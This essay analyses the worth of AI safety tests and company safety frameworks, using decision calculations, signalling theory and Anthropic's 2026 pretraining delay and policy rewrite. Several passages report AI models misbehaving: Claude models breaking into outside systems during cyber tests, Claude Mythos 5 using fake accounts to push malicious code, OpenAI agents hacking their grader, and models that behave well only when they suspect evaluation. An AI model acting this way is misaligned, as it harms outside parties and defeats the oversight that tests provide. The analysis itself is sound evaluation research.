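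Collman and colleagues mainly object to what the companies inferred from their tests. If testers fail to get a dangerous ability out of a model, the model may still have it, and users may find it later with better methods. A test result is therefore a minimum for what the model can do, but several frameworks treated it as a maximum. Collman and colleagues found no framework that properly allowed for tests that miss a danger. They illustrate the problem by adding words to the companies' own sentences. For example, Anthropic wrote that a certain standard "is appropriate" for its current models, and they would have preferred the company to say it believed the standard was appropriate.

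Collman and colleagues also object that the companies listed and guarded against the dangers they could foresee, but didn't estimate the total risk. Anthropic, for instance, acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but left persuasion out of its commitments because nobody understood it well enough. They reply that poor understanding is a reason to give the risk a wide range. A company could justify leaving persuasion out by arguing that the danger was below some stated level, but not by saying that it didn't know how large the danger was.

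Changing the earlier calculation shows how this could affect a decision. Suppose that, of the 10% chance that the model is dangerous, 7 points come from dangers the testers look for and 3 from dangers nobody has thought of, which the test never catches. If the test still catches 80% of what it looks for, the chance that a model is dangerous after passing rises from 2.3% to 4.9%. That is above the 4% level at which monitoring pays for itself, so a company that left out the 3 points would wrongly stop monitoring.

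Collman and colleagues want companies to publish an estimate of the total risk, the reliability of their safeguards, how often their tests miss dangers or raise false alarms, and how much remaining risk they are willing to accept. Anyone working out what a test is worth would need roughly these numbers. One objection is that the numbers would be guesses, and a precise-looking guess can inspire more confidence than it deserves. Collman and colleagues answer that engineers in mature industries make such guesses anyway and revise them, and that critics can argue with a number much more usefully than with a phrase. This seems right for numbers that come with wide ranges. It is less convincing for dangers nobody has thought of, where two careful people's estimates could differ by a factor of a hundred with no evidence to settle the disagreement.

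Their critique also covers published documents, some of which the companies have since replaced, and a company may take more care in practice than its framework requires. Readers can accept the point about missed dangers without sharing their view that catastrophe is very likely.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests, which found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. In August, while collecting material to share with METR, Anthropic came across records that the search had missed, and they contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million records and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four is encouraging, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen,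 and Anthropic knew what these four looked like when it designed the search.

### How the developers answer

Anthropic's August report partly answers the MIRI critique. The company gave explicit arguments about misalignment it might have missed and about whether it had considered enough kinds of threat. It listed as limitations that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believed, and that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. But the report's main claims use phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", which are hard for an outsider to test.

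Anthropic judged it very unlikely that its current models had severe, pervasive misalignment it had not discovered. It gave four reasons: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to produce bad behavior, the way it trained the current models, and its assessment of their alignment. Several moderately strong reasons can add up to a very strong one, but only if they wouldn't all fail together. Four independent checks that each miss 40% of bad models would together miss less than 3% of them, but they might still miss 40% if a single weakness could defeat all four.

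Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has defended the company's record in more general terms, replying to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin rather than to METR or MIRI. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts the exchange. Calvin complained that the latest version of Anthropic's framework drops the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it can't show that the risk is acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed costly steps Anthropic had taken for safety, including strong biological safeguards.

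A test has value only if some result would change what the company does. A company may reasonably want flexibility, since a rule written two years earlier may no longer fit its models, but without a commitment outsiders have to guess whether any result would change its behavior. There is some evidence that results can. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a wave of incidents in 2026.

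Some people at Anthropic share part of the critics' worry. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for the company's staff, evhub (2025) considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. That is compatible with METR's view that the present risk is low.

### Models that suspect a test

The weakness most likely to defeat several checks at once is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could have a clean record, like a driver who slows down only for speed cameras. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic over Opus 4.6 was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment. METR also noted some minor misbehavior that the assessment had not caught, and recommended a deeper investigation. In its August report, Anthropic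 listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

In the calculation, suppose that half of all dangerous models recognise the strong test and behave well during it, so that it catches 40% of dangerous models instead of 80%. The test's value then falls from 7.1 to 3.1. If every dangerous model recognised it, the test would flag only safe models, and a company that acted on the results would do slightly worse than one that never tested. Nobody would notice the problem from the pass rate, because better training would also raise it.

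Researchers have already met this ambiguity. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The testers had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off the usual safeguards against hacking, so these results don't show how often the public version would do this. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether the cause was improved training or the models' awareness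 of the evaluation.

Someone who accepts the first explanation should trust the newer models more, while someone who accepts the second should trust the test less. Running the same test more times won't show which explanation is right. Researchers would need evidence that the model can't tailor to a test, such as records of its behavior in ordinary use, when it has no reason to suspect one, though a careful enough model might always suspect that it is being tested.

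### Entering confidence in a cost-benefit case

An analyst who wants to count warranted confidence as a benefit should first ask what someone will do differently because of it. If a company holds back dangerous models that it would otherwise have released, that is a safety benefit. In the calculation, it appears as a fall in the chance of releasing a dangerous model from 10% to 2%. The analyst will already have counted that fall as risk reduction, so the confidence doesn't need a separate entry.

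Confidence can also be valuable without improving safety. Suppose the model has a 20% probability of being dangerous. Releasing it untested would lose 4 on average, so a sensible company holds it back. With the strong test, the company can release the models that pass, and the average result rises from 0 to 11.2. The test is worth more than before, but the chance of a dangerous release also rises, from zero to 4%, because the company now releases models it would otherwise have held back. The whole gain comes from putting safe models to use, and the analyst should record the extra accidents as a loss. Much of the reassurance that AI companies want from testing is of this kind, since it allows them to release a product. There is nothing wrong with that, but calling it a safety benefit is misleading.

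If nobody will act differently, the confidence is worth nothing as evidence, though it may bring relief that the analyst can value as fear-days. It does harm when it leads people to give up a protection still worth having, and the analyst should then subtract the expected harm, even if the measure itself works a little. For AI, one protection at risk is the willingness to test again. METR accepted the "low" rating mainly because the models of July 2026 could not do enough damage. That reason may no longer hold if a company, regulator or customer relies on the rating for a more capable model.

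## Safety measures as signals of a company's intentions

Testing a model reveals little about what its developer will do next year, when a rival may be about to release something better. To predict that, people have to judge the company's intentions. Any company can say it puts safety first, so many observers look at what a company gives up for safety. Economists have a theory of when such a sacrifice is good evidence of its intentions.

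### Spence's model

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered an employer who can see applicants' education but not their productivity. In his example, workers in one group are worth 1 to the employer and workers in the other are worth 2. An amount of education y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2, counting effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y\* of education and 1 to everyone else.

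Reaching y\* therefore raises a worker's pay by 1. That isn't worth the effort for less productive workers if y\* is above 1, but it is for more productive ones if y\* is below 2. So if the employer sets the requirement between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers meet it. The employer's belief about educated workers is then correct, and nobody has a reason to act differently. Economists call this a *separating equilibrium*.

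The same reasoning applies to a safety measure that costs a careful company 2 and a careless company 6, when a reputation for being careful is worth 4 to either, perhaps in extra sales. The careful company would gain 2 by adopting the measure and the careless company would lose 2, so only the careful company adopts it. Anyone who sees a company adopt the measure can then conclude that the company is careful.

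Signaling works only because the signal is harder for some to send than for others. Spence pointed out that if education were no easier for productive workers, everyone would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it. Anyone who presents a safety measure as a signal should therefore be able to explain why it would be harder on a careless company. An honest outside test is harder on a careless company because that company is more likely to get a bad report.

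It is less clear why a delay would cost a careful company less than a careless one, since a late product loses sales whatever its maker's motives. One possible reason is that the careful company values the safety it gains. Suppose a delay loses either company 6 in sales, and the careful company considers the extra safety worth 4. Its net cost is then 2, while the careless company, which places no value on the safety, bears the full 6. This explanation works only if the company uses the delay to make something safer. An idle delay would cost both companies 6, and neither would choose it for a reputation worth 4.

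### When careless companies can afford it too

A signal can stop working when the reward for sending it grows. The table keeps the costs at 2 and 6 and assumes that half of all companies are careful and that observers take any company without the measure to be careless. It also assumes that a company's reward is proportional to observers' confidence that it is careful, so 50% confidence earns half the full reward.

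| Value of a fully trusted reputation | Careful companies that adopt the measure | Careless companies that adopt it | Observers' confidence that an adopter is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | All | None | 100% |
| 8 | All | One in three | 75% |
| 20 | All | All | 50%, the same as with no signal |

When the reputation is worth 8, some careless companies copy the careful ones. If all the careless companies did, observers' confidence would fall to 50%, and a reward of 4 wouldn't cover their cost of 6. The copying stops when a third of them have joined in, because confidence is then 75% and the reward is 6, equal to their cost.

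At 20, every company adopts the measure, so observers can't use it to tell companies apart. This is called a *pooling equilibrium*. Autor works through an example about schooling in *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*. Companies keep paying for the measure because the first one to stop would look careless.

Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed on the stock market on November 19, 2026, the largest such offering on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If investors value a reputation for safety, a company with that much at stake could afford some expensive safety measures whether or not it was sincere.

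### Honest signals that make nobody safer

In Spence's example, education correctly shows which workers are more productive but teaches them nothing useful. Total output stays the same, which is why Autor calls the spending socially wasteful. Signalling can even leave everyone worse off. If the two groups were the same size and nobody got an education, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5. With signalling, the less productive workers get 1. The more productive workers get 2 but pay more than 0.5 for their education, so they also end up with less than 1.5. If just one of them skipped education, the employer would assume that worker was less productive and pay them 1.

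A safety measure can likewise be honest but useless, as in the earlier example of a two-month delay for a test too crude to find faults.

Counting the company's reward as a benefit to society would also be a mistake. In the first example, the careful company spent 2 to gain 4. If the 4 comes from sales taken from a rival, the rival's loss cancels the gain, and society is left with the cost of 2. The signal could still make people safer if customers moved to a company whose models cause fewer accidents, or if a regulator focused its inspections on companies that had not sent the signal. The analyst should then count the accidents avoided as a benefit of changing others' conduct.

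Wasting money is a poor way for a company to prove good intentions. If observers found burning $50 million as convincing as spending it on finding faults in the company's models, looking for faults would be better because it also reduces risk.

Useful measures are sometimes weaker signals of a company's intentions. Protecting a model against theft makes the public safer, but even a careless company has a selfish reason to do it, since the model may be worth billions. The most informative measures protect people who can't reward the company, such as people in a country where it sells nothing who might be harmed by misuse of its model.

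### Sinking costs and tying hands

A company can also make a promise believable without spending much in advance. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways a government can convince others that it will carry out a threat. It can *sink costs* by paying for something up front, such as a troop mobilisation, or *tie its hands* by making the threat so publicly that voters would punish the leader for backing down.

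An AI company sinks costs when it spends money on testing facilities. It ties its hands when it publishes a rule for halting development and arranges a penalty for breaking that rule, such as losing a contract. Tying hands is usually less wasteful, because a company that follows its rule never incurs the penalty.

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands. But tying their hands also creates a greater risk of war, because a leader who has promised to fight finds it harder to back down. An AI company that ties its hands might similarly have to follow a rule that no longer makes sense.

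The penalty also has to be real, which means outsiders must be able to see that a company has broken its promise, and somebody must be willing to penalize the company. A company that writes its own rules can also loosen them, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its safety framework in 2026. Fearon himself was puzzled that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model doesn't seem to hold in every real case.

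Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two mechanisms differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on keeping the promise. Combining these differences gives four mechanisms, adding *installment costs* and *reducible costs* to Fearon's two. The sender incurs installment costs later, whether or not it keeps its promise. When the United States builds a nuclear base abroad, for example, the construction is a sunk cost and the yearly running expense is an installment cost. The sender incurs reducible costs now but can partly recover them by keeping its promise.

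CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023).

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on keeping the promise? | Examples from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investments in facilities for testing AI; licensing and registration requirements |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only for breaking it | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
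| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems; tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the sender recovers some of the cost by keeping it | Investment in models whose workings people can understand |

CSET defines a costly signal as one for which the sender suffers a penalty "if they back down". This fits tied hands well but sunk costs badly, since money already spent is gone whether or not the sender keeps the promise. The difference matters for AI companies because only the penalty gives them a reason to keep a promise.

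Quek also ran experiments on how credible people find each mechanism. With sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs, a signal with a low cost was no more convincing than one with no cost, and only a high cost added credibility. Reducible costs added credibility even when they were low. Quek was studying relations between states, but if people judge companies in the same way, a company that makes only a small sacrifice for safety may earn no more trust than it would by issuing a press release.

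### Anthropic's announcement of November 30, 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published eleven days after Anthropic's stock market debut, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), outlined a possible law on advanced AI and described what the company was already doing voluntarily. He called these voluntary actions "a demonstration of our belief in these principles", so he intended them at least partly as a signal.

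Anthropic delayed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to have time to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. The company was also moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment and other safety work from teams that make models more capable, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

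The third step was to try a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier, during which Anthropic will not use that model in research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a similar rule in law, with a longer wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The purpose is to limit *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models help to build better models, which then help to build still better ones.

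Part of the training delay had already passed by November 30, so its cost was sunk. The remaining weeks were an installment cost, which Anthropic could still avoid by starting training early. Moving staff is also an installment cost, which the company can end by moving them back. Even if all 100 returned after six weeks, they would have done about twelve person-years of work.

The 14-day wait binds Anthropic only weakly. Because Amodei called it an experiment, the company could drop it later without obviously breaking a promise. Outsiders would also struggle to detect a breach, since they can't see which model Anthropic's researchers are using. But *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay that preceded this one, committed Anthropic to *embedded evaluators*, outside experts with roughly the same access as employees. These evaluators have since started work. If their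 access covers the company's research, they could check whether Anthropic observes the wait.

It is harder to judge how far the training delay sets Anthropic back. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead over the nearest rival. But the delay applies to one stage of training for one model, and research continues in the meantime, so the company may lose much less than six weeks of progress.

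### How far the measures would slow AI

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used a computer model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group expects a waiting period to have a larger effect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's model to estimate how much such a period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

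| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
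| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The figures of 2 to 3 days and 37 days describe different safety measures. The 2 to 3 days are for a single interruption, during which Anthropic's other research continues. The 37 days are for a rule that applies to each new model until superintelligence arrives. Each wait slows the research that produces the next model, so the delays add up and later milestones are pushed back further.

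The waits add up slowly because researchers keep working during them. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The mathematician Olle Häggström made a rougher calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). To be generous to Anthropic, he assumed that AI would escape human control after six more generations of models and that research would stop completely during each 14-day wait. These assumptions give a total delay of 6 × 14 = 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's figure.

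The estimates for the waiting periods may also be generous. Lifland assumed that the 14-day wait would stay in force throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, but Anthropic has announced only an experiment. For the longer wait, Lifland assumed that a law would take effect in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, whereas Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. The two sets of results match closely, but this is weak support for either because both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling and would share any mistake in it.

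In September, Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain "even an extra year or two" for alignment research. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not achieve this, and 126 days is only about a third of a year. But Amodei called the 14-day wait a small first step, and he also wants governments to be able to block dangerous models.

How much a delay reduces risk depends on how the time is used. Testers could prevent a disaster by finding and fixing a serious fault in two weeks, but a two-month delay might prevent nothing if nobody examines the model. These figures also exclude what the transferred staff might achieve and the value of better protection against theft. Lifland also sees some benefit in practising the waiting period before a longer one becomes necessary.

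The estimates affect how much we can learn about Anthropic's intentions from the announcement. If the training delay sets the company's progress back only a few days, a careless company could accept it almost as easily. Anthropic's commercial loss might still be larger, because releasing a product six weeks late means losing six weeks of sales, even if the research behind it has barely slowed. Nobody outside the company can yet tell how large that loss will be.

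### What the announcement might mean

Amodei presents the steps as a sacrifice that rivals can copy. He argues that a company can show a responsible practice is possible, and that competition for staff and customers then pushes others to match it. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), also thought the steps were a sacrifice, pointing especially to the researchers who are changing jobs.

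If this is right, Anthropic should keep to the delay even if a rival releases a better model in December, and should extend it if safety work falls behind, as Amodei has said it will. At least one rival should also take a comparable step. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the September essay. But praise doesn't commit them to anything. It would mean more if one of them announced a fixed waiting period and let outsiders check it.

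A pause could also depend on what rivals do. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a company stop all its frontier training, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody else pauses. That would be a much clearer test of whether rivals will follow. Irving admits that the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its competitors, which companies seldom do. Anthropic's delay is easier to manage because it ends when the company is satisfied with its own progress, whatever its rivals do.

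Häggström thinks the steps are too small to matter. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50. After reading the new essay, he changed the 50 to 85. Lifland is more positive but would rather pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal.

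On this view, Anthropic's next model should come out at about the time it would have anyway, and the 14-day wait should stay at 14 days or be quietly dropped. Another LessWrong commenter, Archimedes, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. If so, Anthropic gave up nothing by waiting, and the delay is no evidence of good intentions. Records of the company's original training schedule and of how it used its computers in November and December could show whether this was the case. A third commenter, Jacob Young, thought a fake pause after such a public statement would be so egregious that someone would blow the whistle. That is a form of tying hands, though it depends on an employee being willing to speak.

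Others suspect that the intended audience is investors or legislators. Karpf was writing about the September essay, before the delay, but his point applies to the delay too. He noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares, and he questioned whether the industry should police itself. A fourth LessWrong commenter pointed out that the six-week delay ends close to the start of a new Congress. Amodei's essay is largely about what Congress should do.

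If investors are the main audience, we would expect Anthropic to publicise its restraint but avoid any step that costs it much revenue. If legislators are the main audience, we would expect it to campaign hardest for rules that it already meets and that would burden its rivals more. Some of Amodei's positions don't fit these predictions well. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect AI companies from being sued. Either policy could be expensive for Anthropic. Its lobbying on actual bills would be better evidence of its intentions than an essay, because it would show whether Anthropic defends those positions when they become inconvenient.

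Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement and closed at $106.45. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, which draws on a Reuters report, adds that the shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before. They were already rising before the announcement, having recovered to about $92, and a single day's trading is weak evidence.

Even if the essay caused the whole rise, investors might have thought the delay would cost little, expected new laws to restrain Anthropic's rivals, or concluded that a careful company was less likely to cause a disaster. A company can also profit from an honest signal; the careful company in the first example came out ahead by 2. The rise would count against the signal only if a careless company could have gained as much by publishing the same essay.

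These explanations can all be partly true. Anthropic might sincerely want a law, take a small step to show that the law is workable, and choose a date when Congress and investors would notice. Mowshowitz's view of the company's record is also mixed. He thinks it sometimes does the right thing when it has to give something up and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times it may have had less choice than outsiders realise.

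### Pauses that follow an incident

Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the November delay, whereas the slowdowns that OpenAI and Anthropic reported earlier in 2026 followed that summer's security incidents. In the most serious incident, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. It became known by the name of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-ins by Anthropic's models were less severe.

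A company has many reasons to pause after an incident. Its engineers need to find the fault, its customers want an explanation, and a second incident would look much worse than the first. Even a careless company might stop for a while, so a pause at that point reveals less about its intentions.

In a made-up example, an observer starts out 50% confident that a company is careful. After an incident, 95% of careful companies and 70% of careless ones would pause, so seeing a pause raises the observer's confidence only to 58%. Without an incident, 30% of careful companies and 5% of careless ones would pause, so a pause raises it to 86%. After an incident, carrying on as before is more revealing than pausing, because it lowers the observer's confidence to 14%.

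The November delay probably falls between these two cases. No new incident forced Anthropic to pause, but the company was under more pressure than usual. Amodei had written in September that every leading AI company should act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it, and a few weeks before the delay METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that pressure would have led 20% of careless companies to pause, the observer's confidence should rise only to 60%, hardly more than after an incident.

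Pausing after an incident may still reduce more risk, because the engineers know which fault to look for and can test whether they fixed it. In November, Anthropic had to decide for itself what to improve and how much was enough. If it finds a serious weakness before training begins in January, the delay will have been very valuable even if it convinced nobody of the company's intentions.

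## Arguments for AI safety frameworks that rest on how others respond

Many supporters of frontier safety frameworks hope that rivals and legislators will copy the frameworks, so that one company's policy makes the whole industry safer. Much of the case for frameworks depends on this, because even a very careful company can't remove the danger from other companies' models. But a legislature confident enough in a framework to copy it might instead decide that no law is needed.

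### The stated aims

In July 2023, seven AI companies made promises to the White House under the headings of safety, security and trust. To earn trust, they promised to help people recognise AI-generated content, report publicly what their models could and couldn't do, and study harms such as bias. The companies intended the promises to lead to law, and to last until regulations covering much the same issues came into force.

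OpenAI and Google DeepMind described narrower aims for their frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is for tracking and preparing for abilities that could cause severe harm, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is for detecting such abilities early and limiting the danger. But in 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind said its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

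Anthropic was more open about wanting to influence others. After a year with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), it said its goal was to offer an example that other companies might draw on when writing their own policies (Anthropic, 2026).

Governments have treated trust as a benefit because it encourages people to use AI. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act listed mistrust as a problem because it would slow AI development in Europe and make the economy less competitive. The Commission estimated that complying with the rules would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, but it gave few figures for the benefits of trust. The UK's 2023 white paper on AI regulation also made public trust one of its main objectives, partly because people who distrust AI are slower to adopt it.

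Wider use is an economic benefit if the products are useful, but it can increase harm. Suppose a rule cuts the expected harm to each user by 10%, and the trust it creates attracts 20% more users. Total expected harm then rises by 8%, because 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. An analyst who counts the new users' gains should also count the harm to them.

### The argument step by step

The argument that a framework makes the industry safer through its effect on others has four premises:

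1. A company's framework makes others more confident that a safety practice is workable.
2. Regulators or rivals then adopt the practice, and would not have done so otherwise.
3. Their adopting it lowers the risk.
4. No cheaper route would achieve as much.

The first premise doesn't require anyone to feel reassured. A legislator who learns that a company tested its models for a year without losing customers has reason to think a testing law would be affordable, even if the tests found serious faults.

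Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's, has given the fullest account of their purpose. He had three main goals. A published policy would push a company to work urgently on safeguards, because falling short would be embarrassing. It would also let companies try out practices that regulation could later require, and help people agree on what the risks were and how to reduce them. A substantial voluntary pause in AI development was not among his core goals, although many people assumed it was.

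Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president, so he has an interest in how people judge its policy. But some of his evidence is unflattering to the company. He thinks the policy strengthened Anthropic's safeguards against misuse by getting many busy teams to cooperate on a shared goal, though he is less sure that it directed security work to the right places. He reports that policymakers care a great deal about which practices are feasible without slowing the industry, which supports the argument's first premise. But he concedes that no law has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause under stated conditions.

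Rivals may copy a practice for reasons unrelated to confidence. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Competition for staff could have this effect even if everyone thought the practice did nothing for safety. This approach also works better for the leading company, and Amodei acknowledges that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

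Confidence matters more directly when companies would prefer to be careful but fear being the only ones. Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both are careful and 1 if both race. A company that is careful while its rival races gains 0. The effect of confidence then depends on how much a company gains by racing while its rival is careful.

| Gain from racing against a careful rival | When should a company be careful? |
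|---|---|
| 2 | When it is more than 50% confident that its rival will be careful |
| 4 | Never |

In the first case, evidence that a rival is careful could make both companies safer. In the second, a company still races even if it becomes more confident in its rival. Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the leaders are in something like the second case, and would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

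A practice that others adopt reduces risk only if they follow it properly. Karnofsky accepts that another company could copy the wording of Anthropic's current policy and still publish useless reports. He expects outsiders to compare the reports themselves, which works only if they can tell a good report from a bad one.

The last premise is easy to overlook. METR could write a model policy without any company adopting it, and a government could pay for a trial of a new testing method. A company could also adopt a practice quietly and publish the results later. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped refine the idea of these policies, argued in 2023 that adopting them would help regulators by showing what companies already did and by making serious precautions seem legitimate. A model policy that no company had adopted would do less of this. But Christiano said he was not a policy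 expert and was relying partly on the impressions of people who were.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic tested part of this argument when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI policy institute GovAI, describes what changed in version 3.0.

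| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready in time | Anthropic would pause development and deployment | No promise to pause |
| Protecting models against theft by hostile states | A requirement at higher levels of capability | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Still required |
| Plans for future safeguards | Broad standards, some of them never defined | A public "Roadmap" of specific goals that are not binding |
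| Reporting | Reports on individual models | An overall Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic also promised to try to match any rival's more effective safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost.

Anthropic's main reason was a *collective action problem*, in which each company's restraint achieves little unless the others also hold back. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

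This reasoning is in some tension with the hope of leading by example. Anthropic expects rivals to copy its Roadmap and Risk Reports, but not a pause. Both expectations can be right, because a report burdens a company much less than a pause. If so, companies will mainly copy safety measures that barely slow them down, and example alone won't get them to adopt the more burdensome ones.

Karnofsky's other reason was the pressure the old policy put on the company's own judgement. Deciding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop training for years, so he felt great pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards would soon be good enough. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had acknowledged that ruling out one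 of its thresholds for AI research was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

A test is worthless if its results change nothing, but Karnofsky describes consequences so severe that the people running the test have a reason not to find a bad result. One remedy is to make the consequences milder. Another is to have someone else decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Williams and Freund criticise Anthropic for still evaluating itself, because the new policy requires outside review of Risk Reports only in narrow circumstances. Karnofsky replies that few suitable reviewers exist and that Anthropic will seek reviews before they become compulsory, as it has since done with METR.

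One announcement by Anthropic fits Karnofsky's account. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company told investors on November 10 that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. It based this on expectations for future models, not on what current models had done. Anthropic may have been more willing to admit this because doing so no longer implied a pause. But it had also revised the threshold since the old policy, METR had just published its own findings on the subject, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose bad news. The announcement is therefore only weak evidence that the rewrite made the company more candid.

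### What the promise was worth to people who relied on it

Critics replied that people had believed the promise and acted on it. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression that its commitment was binding, failed to correct that impression, and lost some people's trust as a result. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the misunderstanding.

A careful reader could have noticed that the promise was conditional. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a catastrophe. The second widened this exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But the exception was in a footnote, so the promise could have misled people even if it was accurate.

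The harm depends on what those people gave up. Because one leading developer had promised to stop when necessary, an employee might have turned down a job at another company, or a legislator might have spent less time on a bill. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happened. Where it did, people were reassured for more than two years and then had less protection than they had planned for.

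Some critics also asked why Anthropic hadn't waited until it needed the exception. Karnofsky answers that the old requirements were already distorting the company's work. He also thinks dropping a promise at the last moment would teach rivals that such promises last only until they become inconvenient. People who had relied on the promise could draw the same lesson from the February rewrite.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0, mainly because dropping the promise to pause made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive, partly because they had already doubted that the company would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more. They also thought that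 a company that believed in the collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. Amodei's November proposal for a federal law partly meets that criticism.

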